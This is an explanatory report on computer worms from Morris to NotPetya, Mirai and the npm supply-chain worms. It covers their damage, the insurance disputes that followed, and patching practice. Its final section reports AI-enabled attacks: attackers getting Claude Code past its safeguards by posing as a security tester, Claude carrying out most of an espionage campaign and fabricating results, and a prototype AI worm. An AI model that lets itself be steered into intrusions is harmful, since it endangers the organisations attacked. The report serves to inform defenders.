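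One unpatched computer could thus endanger all the patched ones. A company that had patched 99.9% of its 40,000 computers would still have had 40 open to the exploit, and one useful password on any of them could have been enough for NotPetya to reach the rest. Even if every computer had been patched, the attackers could still have got in through the M.E.Doc server, which they already controlled. At Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. If it started from a single machine, the number of infected machines at first doubled about every seven seconds, slightly faster than with Slammer.

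Nobody seems to have counted how many machines NotPetya infected through the exploit and how many through stolen passwords. We therefore can't tell from the outbreak how well owners had patched after WannaCry, and their patching may have protected some networks. The outbreak does show that fixing one flaw is poor protection against a worm with other ways in, even six weeks after the previous attack. Defenses prompted by one attack work best against similar attacks, and attackers can choose how similar to make the next one.

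### The damage

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and news reports for losses at listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia. The eight companies they studied lost $1.8 billion in total.

| Company | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales halted |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | European subsidiary still doing some work by hand six weeks later |
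| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Computers, phones and gates down at ports |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Global logistics disrupted |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing halted at several sites |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | Hospitals' dictation service affected |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Some sites without email for days |
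| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Limited, because its systems were not fully integrated |

Many accounts, including The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, put the total damage worldwide above $10 billion. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The calculation doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check it.

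Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) attributes another common figure, that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage, to the security company ESET. ESET was probably counting infections, because the figure can hardly refer to money. If the $1.8 billion lost outside Ukraine were at most a fifth of the total, Ukraine would have lost at least $7.2 billion, or more than 6% of its annual economic output.

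The losses also spread to companies the worm did not infect. Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared them with businesses of similar size in the same industry and country whose suppliers were not hit. Before the attack, the two groups' profits followed similar trends. Afterwards, the customers' operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of their assets relative to the other group, about a quarter of the typical level. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

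The study estimates the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost, and describes this as conservative. But the standard error implies a 95% range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The two losses add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure. However, the sum is not a reliable total, because it leaves out Ukraine, private companies and hospitals, and because some of the customers' lost profit probably went to their competitors.

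Crosignani and colleagues call the attack a "wake-up call" for these customers, and their comparison with similar companies supports the phrase. Within six months, the customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than the similar companies had. In 2018 they were also more likely to drop the affected supplier. A second shipping company is useful whatever goes wrong with the first, so this is a broader improvement than a patch. But the data end in 2018, and the change did not make anyone's computers harder to attack.

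### Rebuilding from nothing

Maersk had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a university case study (Columbia SIPA, 2022). The worm affected loading and unloading at 76 of its ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy (*Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*). Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its staff did the work by hand in the meantime, and volume fell by only 20%. Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and spent $84 million investigating the attack and restoring its networks.

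Reinstalling everything at once removes a lot of old software, but the new installations begin to age immediately. Extra staff are more likely to make a lasting difference. After the attack, Maersk was hiring 26 people a week and planned to have 4,500 to 5,000 IT employees within 18 months, though that figure covers all IT work, not just security. No before-and-after comparison of the victims' security seems to exist, so the main evidence that they became safer is how much money they spent.

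### Who pays for an act of war?

Merck had property insurance against "all risks", including corrupted data, with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. It claimed about $1.4 billion. Most of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the insurers' consultant had concluded that Russia was very likely behind the attack.

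In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled that Merck was entitled to assume the war exclusion in its policies meant traditional warfare. The insurers had barely changed the wording for many years, even though they knew that cyberattacks, some of them by states, were becoming more common. By May 2023 many insurers had settled, but eight were still contesting just under $700 million. The appeal court ruled against them, finding that they could win only by stretching the word "hostile" "to its outer limit" (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*).

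The state's supreme court never decided the question because the remaining insurers settled just before the hearing in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. Mondelez had already settled a similar $100 million dispute with its insurer, Zurich.

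By then insurers were rewriting their exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, announced that from March 2023 policies covering only cyber risks would have to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. In its guide *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons links the announcement to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The insurance broker Howden says in *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks* that NotPetya first made insurers focus on such attacks. Both events probably influenced the new rules.

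Some Lloyd's insurers thought the rules put them at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), but Lloyd's tightened them anyway. From July 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) banned new cyber policies that lacked a compliant clause. From 2025, insurers had to be explicit if they covered cyberattacks that were part of a war but hit countries outside it, for example by offering the cover as a separate product.

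Whether insurance would cover a company like Merck against a second NotPetya depends on which of the permitted clauses its policy contains. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. A milder one excludes attacks that are part of a war but otherwise covers losses outside the country that the attack has crippled. Under that clause, Merck might recover its American losses unless the insurer could show that the attack was part of Russia's war against Ukraine, which began in 2014. No court has settled such questions. Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that the new clauses were largely untested and that many insurers outside Lloyd's still used wording from before the Second World War.

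The new insurance exclusions are a lasting institutional change, and NotPetya clearly contributed to them, but they protect insurers' finances rather than computers. Companies that bear more of the loss may invest more in security, or they may have less money to recover with. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Blaming Russia

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the White House followed within hours. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too, as Fortune (2018) reported. The victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, but a worm that spreads through company networks can easily reach countries its makers did not target.

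The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and the earlier attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid, but the officers were out of reach in Russia. The GRU went on attacking Ukraine. No later Russian attack has done as much damage outside Ukraine, perhaps because of the sanctions. The GRU may also have decided that a worm it couldn't control was bad for Russia.

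### Poisoned updates after NotPetya

NotPetya gave software makers good reason to guard their update systems, yet in 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service used the same method on SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software. As many as 18,000 organisations installed updates containing a backdoor, and the attackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. Because they were spying, they avoided attention, and nobody noticed the backdoor for about nine months. In May 2021 a presidential order called for security requirements for software sold to the federal government. NotPetya had not led to anything similar in the United States, perhaps because few American officials had heard of M.E.Doc.

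Since 2025, attackers have combined poisoned updates with self-spreading code. JavaScript programmers build their software largely from free packages in npm, a public registry. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 of these packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). When a programmer installed a poisoned package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, then used them to publish poisoned versions of that programmer's packages. The worm can spread this way only when a package is installed, but many companies' systems install packages automatically whenever they build software.

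GitHub, which owns npm, responded by phasing out the long-lived tokens that programmers had used to publish packages. In November a second wave hit almost 500 packages, according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

In August 2026 a variant called ChainDrop got past a more ambitious defence, provenance, which is a signed record of the source code and build system behind a package. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers took over the GitHub account of a programmer who maintained keyv, a package with about 127 million downloads a week. They changed the source code and had the project's normal release process publish it, so the poisoned versions came with valid provenance. Provenance can expose tampering after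 a package is built, but it doesn't help when the attacker controls the source. Muncaster counts more than 430 compromised packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives about three times as many.

*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a month later the security company Aikido found a known version of Shai-Hulud in four new releases, after a gap of 111 days. In October the security blogger Trent wrote in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) that such attacks had gone "from novel to ordinary" within the year.

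These counts show no sign that the first wave made npm harder to attack, although they depend heavily on whose accounts the attackers manage to steal. Detection does look faster. The backdoor in M.E.Doc went unnoticed for more than ten weeks, while several security companies had published analyses of ChainDrop by the day after it began. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a worm that poisons hundreds of public packages is much easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. Even a day gives a program that steals passwords as soon as somebody installs it plenty of time to do harm.

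### Did earlier attacks prepare Ukraine for 2022?

Ukraine is the best case for the idea that attacks leave networks more secure. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. An attack on Kyiv's grid followed a year later, and NotPetya came in 2017. Western governments blame all three on a GRU unit known as Sandworm.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many observers expected cyberattacks to cripple the country, but its government and most of its networks kept working. Hackers attacked about 70 government websites in January, and most were back within hours. In April, Ukraine's computer emergency team, with help from ESET and Microsoft, stopped an attack on an energy company by Sandworm, which was using a new version of its 2016 grid malware. This is the strongest piece of evidence for inoculation, because the attacker,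 the type of target and much of the code were the same as in 2016, and defenders had had five years to study them.

Foreign help contributed to that success and many others, however. An American military team had spent the weeks before the invasion looking for intruders in Ukrainian networks, and Western companies provided free security services. Ukraine also moved government data to cloud services abroad, where missiles couldn't reach it. Ukrainian law had prohibited this until parliament changed it a week before the invasion. NotPetya had wiped computers across the country almost five years earlier without prompting that change, so the new law should be credited to the threat of invasion.

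Russia's attackers also had limits. A destructive cyberattack can take months to prepare and may work only once, while a missile can destroy a substation the same day. Russian commanders who expected to take Kyiv quickly may also have wanted its phones and power stations intact. Hackers still disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe on the morning of the invasion, and Sandworm caused another power cut that October while missiles were hitting the grid.

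The attack on Kyivstar in December 2023 is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that past attacks inoculate networks against later ones. Kyivstar is Ukraine's largest phone company, with about 24 million mobile customers, and hackers shut down its network across the country. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. By December, Ukraine had endured eight years of serious cyberattacks and nearly two years of full-scale war, yet a large, well-funded company had failed to notice intruders for months. It restored its services in about a week, at a cost of some $90 million.

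Earlier attacks probably helped Ukraine defend itself, particularly its energy companies and its computer emergency response team, which knew Sandworm's methods well by 2022. But those defenders had faced the same attacker year after year and had to stay alert. Most of NotPetya's victims elsewhere faced Sandworm only once, so Ukraine's experience is weak evidence about whether a single early attack would have prepared them for a worse one.

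## What lasted, what faded, and why

Owners rushed to patch after nearly every outbreak from 1988 to 2017, but most of the improvements that lasted were made later by other people. A dash in the table means no clear change.

| Outbreak | Patch to worm | Immediate patching | Change in products | Change in institutions | Evidence of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | No patch beforehand | Most sites clean in two days, but some vendors had no patch a month later | Hidden password files, perhaps somewhat sooner | CERT; first jury conviction under the hacking law | CERT still a trusted source in 2003, but buffer overruns still common |
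| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | 23 days (Code Red) | 64% of surveyed machines within about six weeks | Microsoft's security programme | – | Next version of IIS needed one security bulletin in two years; both worms still spreading in 2002 |
| Slapper, 2002 | 45 days | Vulnerable servers fell from 60% to about 33% | – | – | Three in ten still vulnerable two months later |
| Slammer, 2003 | Six months | Not measured; many networks blocked the port within an hour | Easier patch installer | – | Some filters and traffic limits still running in 2023 |
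| Blaster and Sasser, 2003–04 | 26 days; about 18 days | Not measured | Windows firewall on by default; more automatic updates | Monthly patches | A similar flaw in 2006 did little harm |
| Conficker, 2008 | Four weeks | 30% of Windows computers unpatched after almost three months | – | Working group; procedure for blocking domain names | Group's methods copied; nearly a million machines infected in 2014 |
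| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | Infected GP practices running again within a week | Old file-sharing protocol off by default, as already planned | Central monitoring of NHS machines | 1.8 million devices monitored in 2026 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 days | Not measured | – | Insurance exclusions; sanctions | Poisoned updates worked again in 2020 and 2025–26 |

### Changes that outlived the news coverage

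Administrators did rush to patch in response to outbreaks, as Rescorla observed on servers after Slapper. But each rush fixed only one flaw, and most machines were unpatched again when the next one appeared. Some gains faded within weeks. In Netcraft's surveys, open administration pages were more common in October 2001 than before Code Red.

The changes that lasted didn't depend on people remembering the worms that prompted them. A Windows user in 2010 had a firewall without having heard of Blaster, and CERT's staff did their work because it was their job. Filters left over from Slammer survived partly because nobody got around to removing them. By contrast, the volunteers who fought Conficker had to keep up their effort, and they were worn out within about a year.

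The most useful changes also came slowly. Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall a year after Blaster and three years after Code Red, when worms had already embarrassed the company repeatedly. It could then protect most of the world's desktop computers with one update. Nobody could do the same after NotPetya, because thousands of separate companies run their own update systems. This probably explains much of why the earlier worms led to a lasting technical fix, while NotPetya mostly led to lawsuits and new insurance clauses.

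However, the record somewhat overstates how well institutional changes lasted, because agencies that survive publish annual reports, while a quiet cut to a security budget two years after an outbreak leaves little trace.

### Why fast worms became rare after 2004

After Sasser, fast worms that reached the whole internet became rare. Conficker spread more slowly, and WannaCry didn't appear until 2017. The usual explanations are safer defaults, home routers that hide machines from scans, port filtering, cloud services that update themselves, and criminals who would rather make money unnoticed than cause visible disruption.

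Cloud services came too late to have started the decline. Amazon began renting out servers only in 2006, when Seltzer was already writing about the end of the worm era. Cloud services may help now, because one operator can patch the machines that thousands of customers use. Nurse cites advice that small firms should buy software as a service for this reason. But nobody seems to have measured how many vulnerable machines the move to cloud services has removed.

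The effects of defaults, routers and filters are harder to separate because all three reduce the number of machines that a scan can reach, and they spread during the same years. A home router, for example, normally drops unsolicited incoming packets, much as the Windows firewall does.

The flaw of August 2006 helps separate the effect of Service Pack 2's defaults from that of other protections. The exploit could not take over machines with Service Pack 2. But both this attack and Zotob relied mainly on older versions of Windows without the new defaults, and Stewart expected only about a quarter as many infections as Zotob had caused, so something else must have protected the older machines. Stewart mentioned port filtering, and some owners had probably replaced their computers or bought routers in the meantime.

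Lewis's accident with his filter is more direct evidence, because Slammer infected a customer's machine soon after the filter was gone. Conficker and WannaCry also spread especially well inside offices, where all three barriers are weaker. We would expect this if the barriers were holding worms back on the open internet.

Barriers can't explain why BlueKeep led to no major worm, though, because nearly a million vulnerable machines were exposed. The exploit was unreliable, but the attackers who used it chose to make money quietly. Verizon's latest annual study attributes 88% of data breaches to criminals who wanted money, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. That fits the idea that attackers had lost interest in worms, but the figure is for 2025 and can't show that motives changed around 2004.

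Barriers probably did most to limit the damage when attackers tried to spread through Windows machines. Attackers also probably tried less often because they were seeking profit and preferred to go unnoticed. That preference gives no protection from someone who wants to cause damage, as in the NotPetya attack, whereas barriers work against any attacker.

### Mirai and the factory password

The Mirai botnet is another test of these explanations, and of whether the lessons of the Windows worms carried over to other products. In 2016 it infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic.

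*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai spread. An infected device probed random addresses for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. If a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory settings. If the device's login was on the list, each round of guesses had only about a one-in-six chance of including it, but Mirai kept returning. Breaking in by guessing logins was at least as old as the Father Christmas worm of 1988.

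The researchers monitored 4.7 million addresses and identified Mirai's probes by a number in each packet that should have been random but always matched its destination address. They saw probes from 55.4 million addresses in seven months. Because many devices change address, the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices scanning at the start of each hour rather than from this total.

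| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 (peak) |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Antonakakis and colleagues put Mirai's early doubling time at about 75 minutes, slower than Code Red or Blaster. That rate can't have held all day, because growth from 11,000 to 64,500 infected devices is only two and a half doublings. Most of the devices had slow processors or slow connections, but together they were powerful. On 21 September they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the size of the average attack on the site. A month later, an attack on Dyn, which helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

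Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and other makers of the devices that Mirai infected had not applied the lessons of Windows worms such as Blaster. Antonakakis and colleagues blame the outbreak on the absence of practices that desktop software makers had adopted over the previous two decades, such as closing ports by default and installing updates automatically. The infected devices included home routers, which had earlier helped to hide PCs from worms.

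Mirai also counts against the idea that criminals had given up on scanning the whole internet. Hundreds of thousands of devices were reachable with known passwords, and attackers scanned for them. After the source code became public on 30 September, other groups built their own versions, and the researchers found 33 separate sets of control servers. This evidence makes barriers look like a more important cause of the decline of Windows worms. It doesn't refute the profit explanation, because flooding websites is conspicuous anyway and Mirai's operators had no reason to hide it.

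### How Mirai shrank

Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could soon be reinfected if it kept its factory password. Network operators seem to have done much of the clean-up. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90% at Vietnam's VNPT and 80% at the Latin American operator Claro. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total fall. If individual owners had been changing their passwords, the decline would probably have been more even across networks.

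Automatic updates worked faster. The November peak came from a new version that exploited a flaw in how internet providers remotely manage customers' routers. It caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which updated its customers' routers soon after the attack without needing their help. Several European networks that had suddenly joined the most infected had dropped back by 10 December, two weeks after the new version appeared, which Antonakakis and colleagues credit to prompt patching.

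### Have the password laws worked?

California passed the first law against default passwords in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It requires connected devices to have a "reasonable security feature". Winston & Strawn's *California Passes First State Law Requiring Manufacturers to Secure Internet Connected Devices* explains that if people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the maker must give each unit a unique password or force the buyer to set a new one before using it.

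Britain's ban on guessable default passwords took effect in April 2024. Makers must also tell customers how long a product will receive security updates. The Record presented the ban as a response to the kind of sloppy practice Mirai had exposed, though the ban came more than seven years after the attack on Dyn.

Nobody seems to have measured whether either law has reduced infections. Mirai had shrunk by five-sixths from its peak before California passed its law, so that decline can't be evidence that the law worked. Both laws cover new products, so they reduce the inflow of weak devices but leave old cameras running until somebody throws them away. They also don't apply directly in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, where Mirai was most common. Those three countries had over 40% of the infected devices.

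The laws could still help people in those countries if makers sell the same version everywhere. The security writer Schneier says in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* that such rules benefit everyone for this reason. That is plausible, since designing a second, less secure version costs money and gains little. But if makers do this, the laws' effect will be harder to measure, because no country without the more secure version will be left for comparison.

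There are reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Schneier, in *New IoT Security Regulations*, warned that companies could exploit the vague word "reasonable" in California's law. Bloomberg Law's *Sizing Up California's New Password Legislation* pointed out that inspectors can easily buy a baby monitor in a shop but may never see a device sold between businesses inside a larger product. Bitdefender argued that fixing the password on a device's settings page isn't enough. Mirai came in through Telnet, which may have a separate login that the owner doesn't know about.

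Some business equipment still has built-in passwords. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers were using one in Cisco Expressway, a product for business calls, to take full control of devices.

### Is patching faster now?

Patching has probably become faster since the early worms, but not steadily. The Qualys records that Abbasi describes imply that in 2022 organisations left about 45% of known-exploited flaws open four weeks after CISA listed them, compared with 35% in 2025, even though patching slowed that year.

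CISA lists a flaw only once attackers are using it, so patching after a listing can be roughly compared with patching after Slapper. About 60% of Rescorla's servers were vulnerable when Slapper appeared, and their owners fixed a little under half of those in the following weeks. In 2025 about 88% of the affected installations were still vulnerable when CISA listed the flaw, and owners fixed three-fifths of those within four weeks. Today's organisations therefore seem to patch a larger share of their vulnerable machines once an attack is known, though fewer have patched beforehand. The comparison favours today's organisations, because the 2025 figures come from Qualys's customers, who pay for a tool that finds their unpatched machines, while Rescorla's servers were a more ordinary sample.

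Verizon's own figures look worse. The more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi's median of nine days is probably lower because it counts each installation separately, whereas a full fix means fixing every affected machine. The 43-day figure matters more against malware like NotPetya, which could spread from one unpatched computer to the rest of a network.

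Organisations had more flaws to fix, which explains at least part of the slowdown. The typical organisation in Verizon's study had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. Abbasi reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million installations before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but their share of the total fell because the total grew by 78%. The study's data end in October 2025, and CPO Magazine concludes that the AI advances of 2026 played no part.

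Attackers have become much quicker to exploit flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the attack came before the patch, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says now happens routinely.

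That average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few secret attacks lasting months can lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean attackers get to most flaws before the vendor does. Attacks before a patch aren't new, either. Attackers were already using Conficker's flaw when Microsoft fixed it. Still, owners had a patch at least two and a half weeks before every worm from Code Red to NotPetya, apart from smaller outbreaks such as Zotob, and they can't count on that now.

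More break-ins now begin with a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% started this way, putting flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Mandiant reports a similar share, 32%, but flaws have led its list for six years, so the change in ranking depends partly on which company's cases are counted.

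### Three days to patch

CISA's list binds federal civilian agencies, and its deadlines have become much tighter. Tenable reports that a directive of 10 June 2026 sorts flaws into 16 levels by how exposed and dangerous they are. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls that deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a fix already exists.

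It is too early to say whether agencies can comply. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new timelines in full, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. CISA has already begun setting three-day deadlines, including one for the Cisco flaw. The work is also growing, with 324 additions to the list in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

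A deadline set soon after a flaw is listed can still fall long after its patch. On 21 October 2026, Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, received a patch for a buffer overrun. On 6 November, Rojas (2026) reported in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* that CISA had confirmed attacks and given agencies until the 10th. An agency that waited for the deadline would have been vulnerable for 20 days after the patch, almost as long as owners had to patch before Code Red.

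### Why owners still wait

Waiting can be a sensible choice. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the expected cost of patching with the expected cost of leaving a machine alone. In slightly simplified notation, an owner should patch at the first time t when

F(t)·R + P ≤ B(t)·H

F is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and P is the cost of installing the patch. B is the chance of a break-in if the owner doesn't patch, and H is the cost of that break-in. F falls as other people try the patch, and B rises as attackers learn to use the flaw.

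They then checked 112 patches from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%), and half of those problems came to light within about 17 days. If installing a patch costs nothing and a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, an owner should patch on the first day when the risk of a break-in is above 1.8%. If a break-in and a bad patch cost the same, that threshold rises to 18%.

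Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting either ten or thirty days before installing a patch, because the discovery of faults in patches slowed at about those points. A ten-day wait would have been short enough for every worm in the table that had a patch beforehand, but a thirty-day wait would have been too long for Code Red, Blaster, Sasser and Conficker. They acknowledged that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since someone has to install patches early to find the faults.

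With attackers now moving faster, even a ten-day delay is hard to justify for a machine that anyone on the internet can reach. But owners still fear that patches will break their systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks around the world. Nurse cites an estimate that it cost $5.4 billion in the United States alone, and a survey in which over half of professionals thought badly executed patches were a bigger risk to stability than a data breach. Most known flaws are also never exploited, so skipping a patch usually does no harm.

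Patching often depends on staff time and attention. Small firms may have nobody whose job includes patching. Equifax, the American credit agency, lost data on 147 million people in 2017 after failing to patch. It had plenty of staff, but its head of IT called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down". In another survey Nurse cites, 72% of respondents left some patches uninstalled because they found it hard to decide which ones mattered most. Automation should help with this, and 76% of organisations in one study already used it for at least some patches.

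Patching deadlines also have little effect on equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports or won't let anyone else update. According to NHS guidance, patching a medical device can take three months from the patch's release.

Mirai is the hardest case because H includes only the owner's losses. An infected camera can help attack a website on another continent and still work normally for its owner. If H is close to zero, the owner has no financial reason to patch, however likely an infection is, and may not know when one has happened. The maker has already been paid, and Schneier notes that American law makes it hard to hold companies liable for poor software security. Most of Mirai's devices were in South America and Asia, while most of its targets were in the United States, so the victims were not the owners' customers and often not the makers' either. Automatic updates avoid this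 problem because they bring P close to zero and don't require the owner to decide.

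## AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and 2026, and how defenders responded

From Morris to NotPetya, worms followed instructions their authors had written in advance. Since 2025, attackers have also used AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out each step based on the result of the last. The best-known cases so far are break-ins at individual organisations, not worms, but they are the first evidence of whether attacks using AI change what defenders do.

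### How anyone knew that AI was involved

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest large case. Attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's AI model Claude, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded. They got around Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state.

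Anthropic knew the attackers were using AI because they used its own service, which its staff monitor for abuse. That is strong evidence that Claude took part. The 80–90% figure for Claude's share of the work is harder to assess, since only Anthropic could see the sessions and the figure depends on what counts as work. Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that other defenders could search for.

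Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, write that Anthropic can't see attacks that use other companies' models. Nobody can monitor a freely downloadable model that an attacker runs on private machines. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who used a service that monitors its customers. Egan and Nie also write that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had used AI. Even ordinary failures can take months to explain. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, people suspected foreign spies, but investigators eventually found a badly prepared system and an amateur attack.

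In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies over about a month, starting in December 2025, and had taken about 150 gigabytes of data. Its evidence came from the attacker's conversations with Claude, which it had found. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but this did not fix the weaknesses in the agencies' systems. The extent of the theft is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no break-in, and the 195 million taxpayer records that Gambit mentioned outnumber Mexico's population, so they must include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

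On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed cyberattacks involving AI agents and said that every attack it knew of had succeeded (Swiss NCSC, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*). Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes power, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages, and the attackers were unknown.

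The four-out-of-five figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because an organisation that blocks an attack may never notice it, and small companies had reported theirs voluntarily. The agency also has not explained how it established AI's role. It may have recognised traces of AI tools, since it shares technical indicators for detecting them with infrastructure operators. Speed alone would be poor evidence of AI, because Slammer was faster than any AI agent and was only a 376-byte program.

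### Old weaknesses, less time

The agents that the Swiss agency describes mostly look for default or easily guessed passwords and for known flaws in systems connected to the internet. The Father Christmas worm used a default password in 1988, and Mirai used dozens in 2016. But agents now find these weaknesses in a fraction of the time a person would need, and switch to another known method when a defence stops them.

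Other countries saw much the same thing that week. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) quotes Britain's NCSC, which had noticed "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. The weaknesses it listed include missing login requirements, as well as passwords that programmers had left in shared code. Italy's response team had seen AI agents break into many systems within a few hours. Each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to look for unusual timing, volume or order.

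The Swiss agency also says that the number of attack agents available online has nearly doubled since October. The count doesn't reflect how widely each agent is used, so harm may not have grown at the same rate.

The agency advises installing critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. US agencies now get three days for the worst flaws, and most organisations take far longer than 24 hours. The agency also recommends putting fewer systems on the internet, requiring a second check at every login, and giving each account as little access as possible. These three measures would also have hindered several of the earlier worms, and unlike patches, they work against undiscovered flaws.

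### Worms that don't depend on one flaw

No AI-driven worm is known to have spread on the internet, but researchers have built a prototype and tested it in an isolated virtual network (Guan et al., 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It ran on a model anyone can download, which the researchers did not name (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*), so a company couldn't have stopped it by closing an account, the step Anthropic took in the Mexican case.

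David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who knew the research but didn't take part in it, told Mogensen that AI worms are especially dangerous because they don't attack a single weakness. The Morris worm and NotPetya also had several ways to break in, but their authors had chosen them beforehand, so defenders could list them all by analyzing the code. An AI worm can look for a different weakness on each machine, so defenders can't get a full list from a captured copy.

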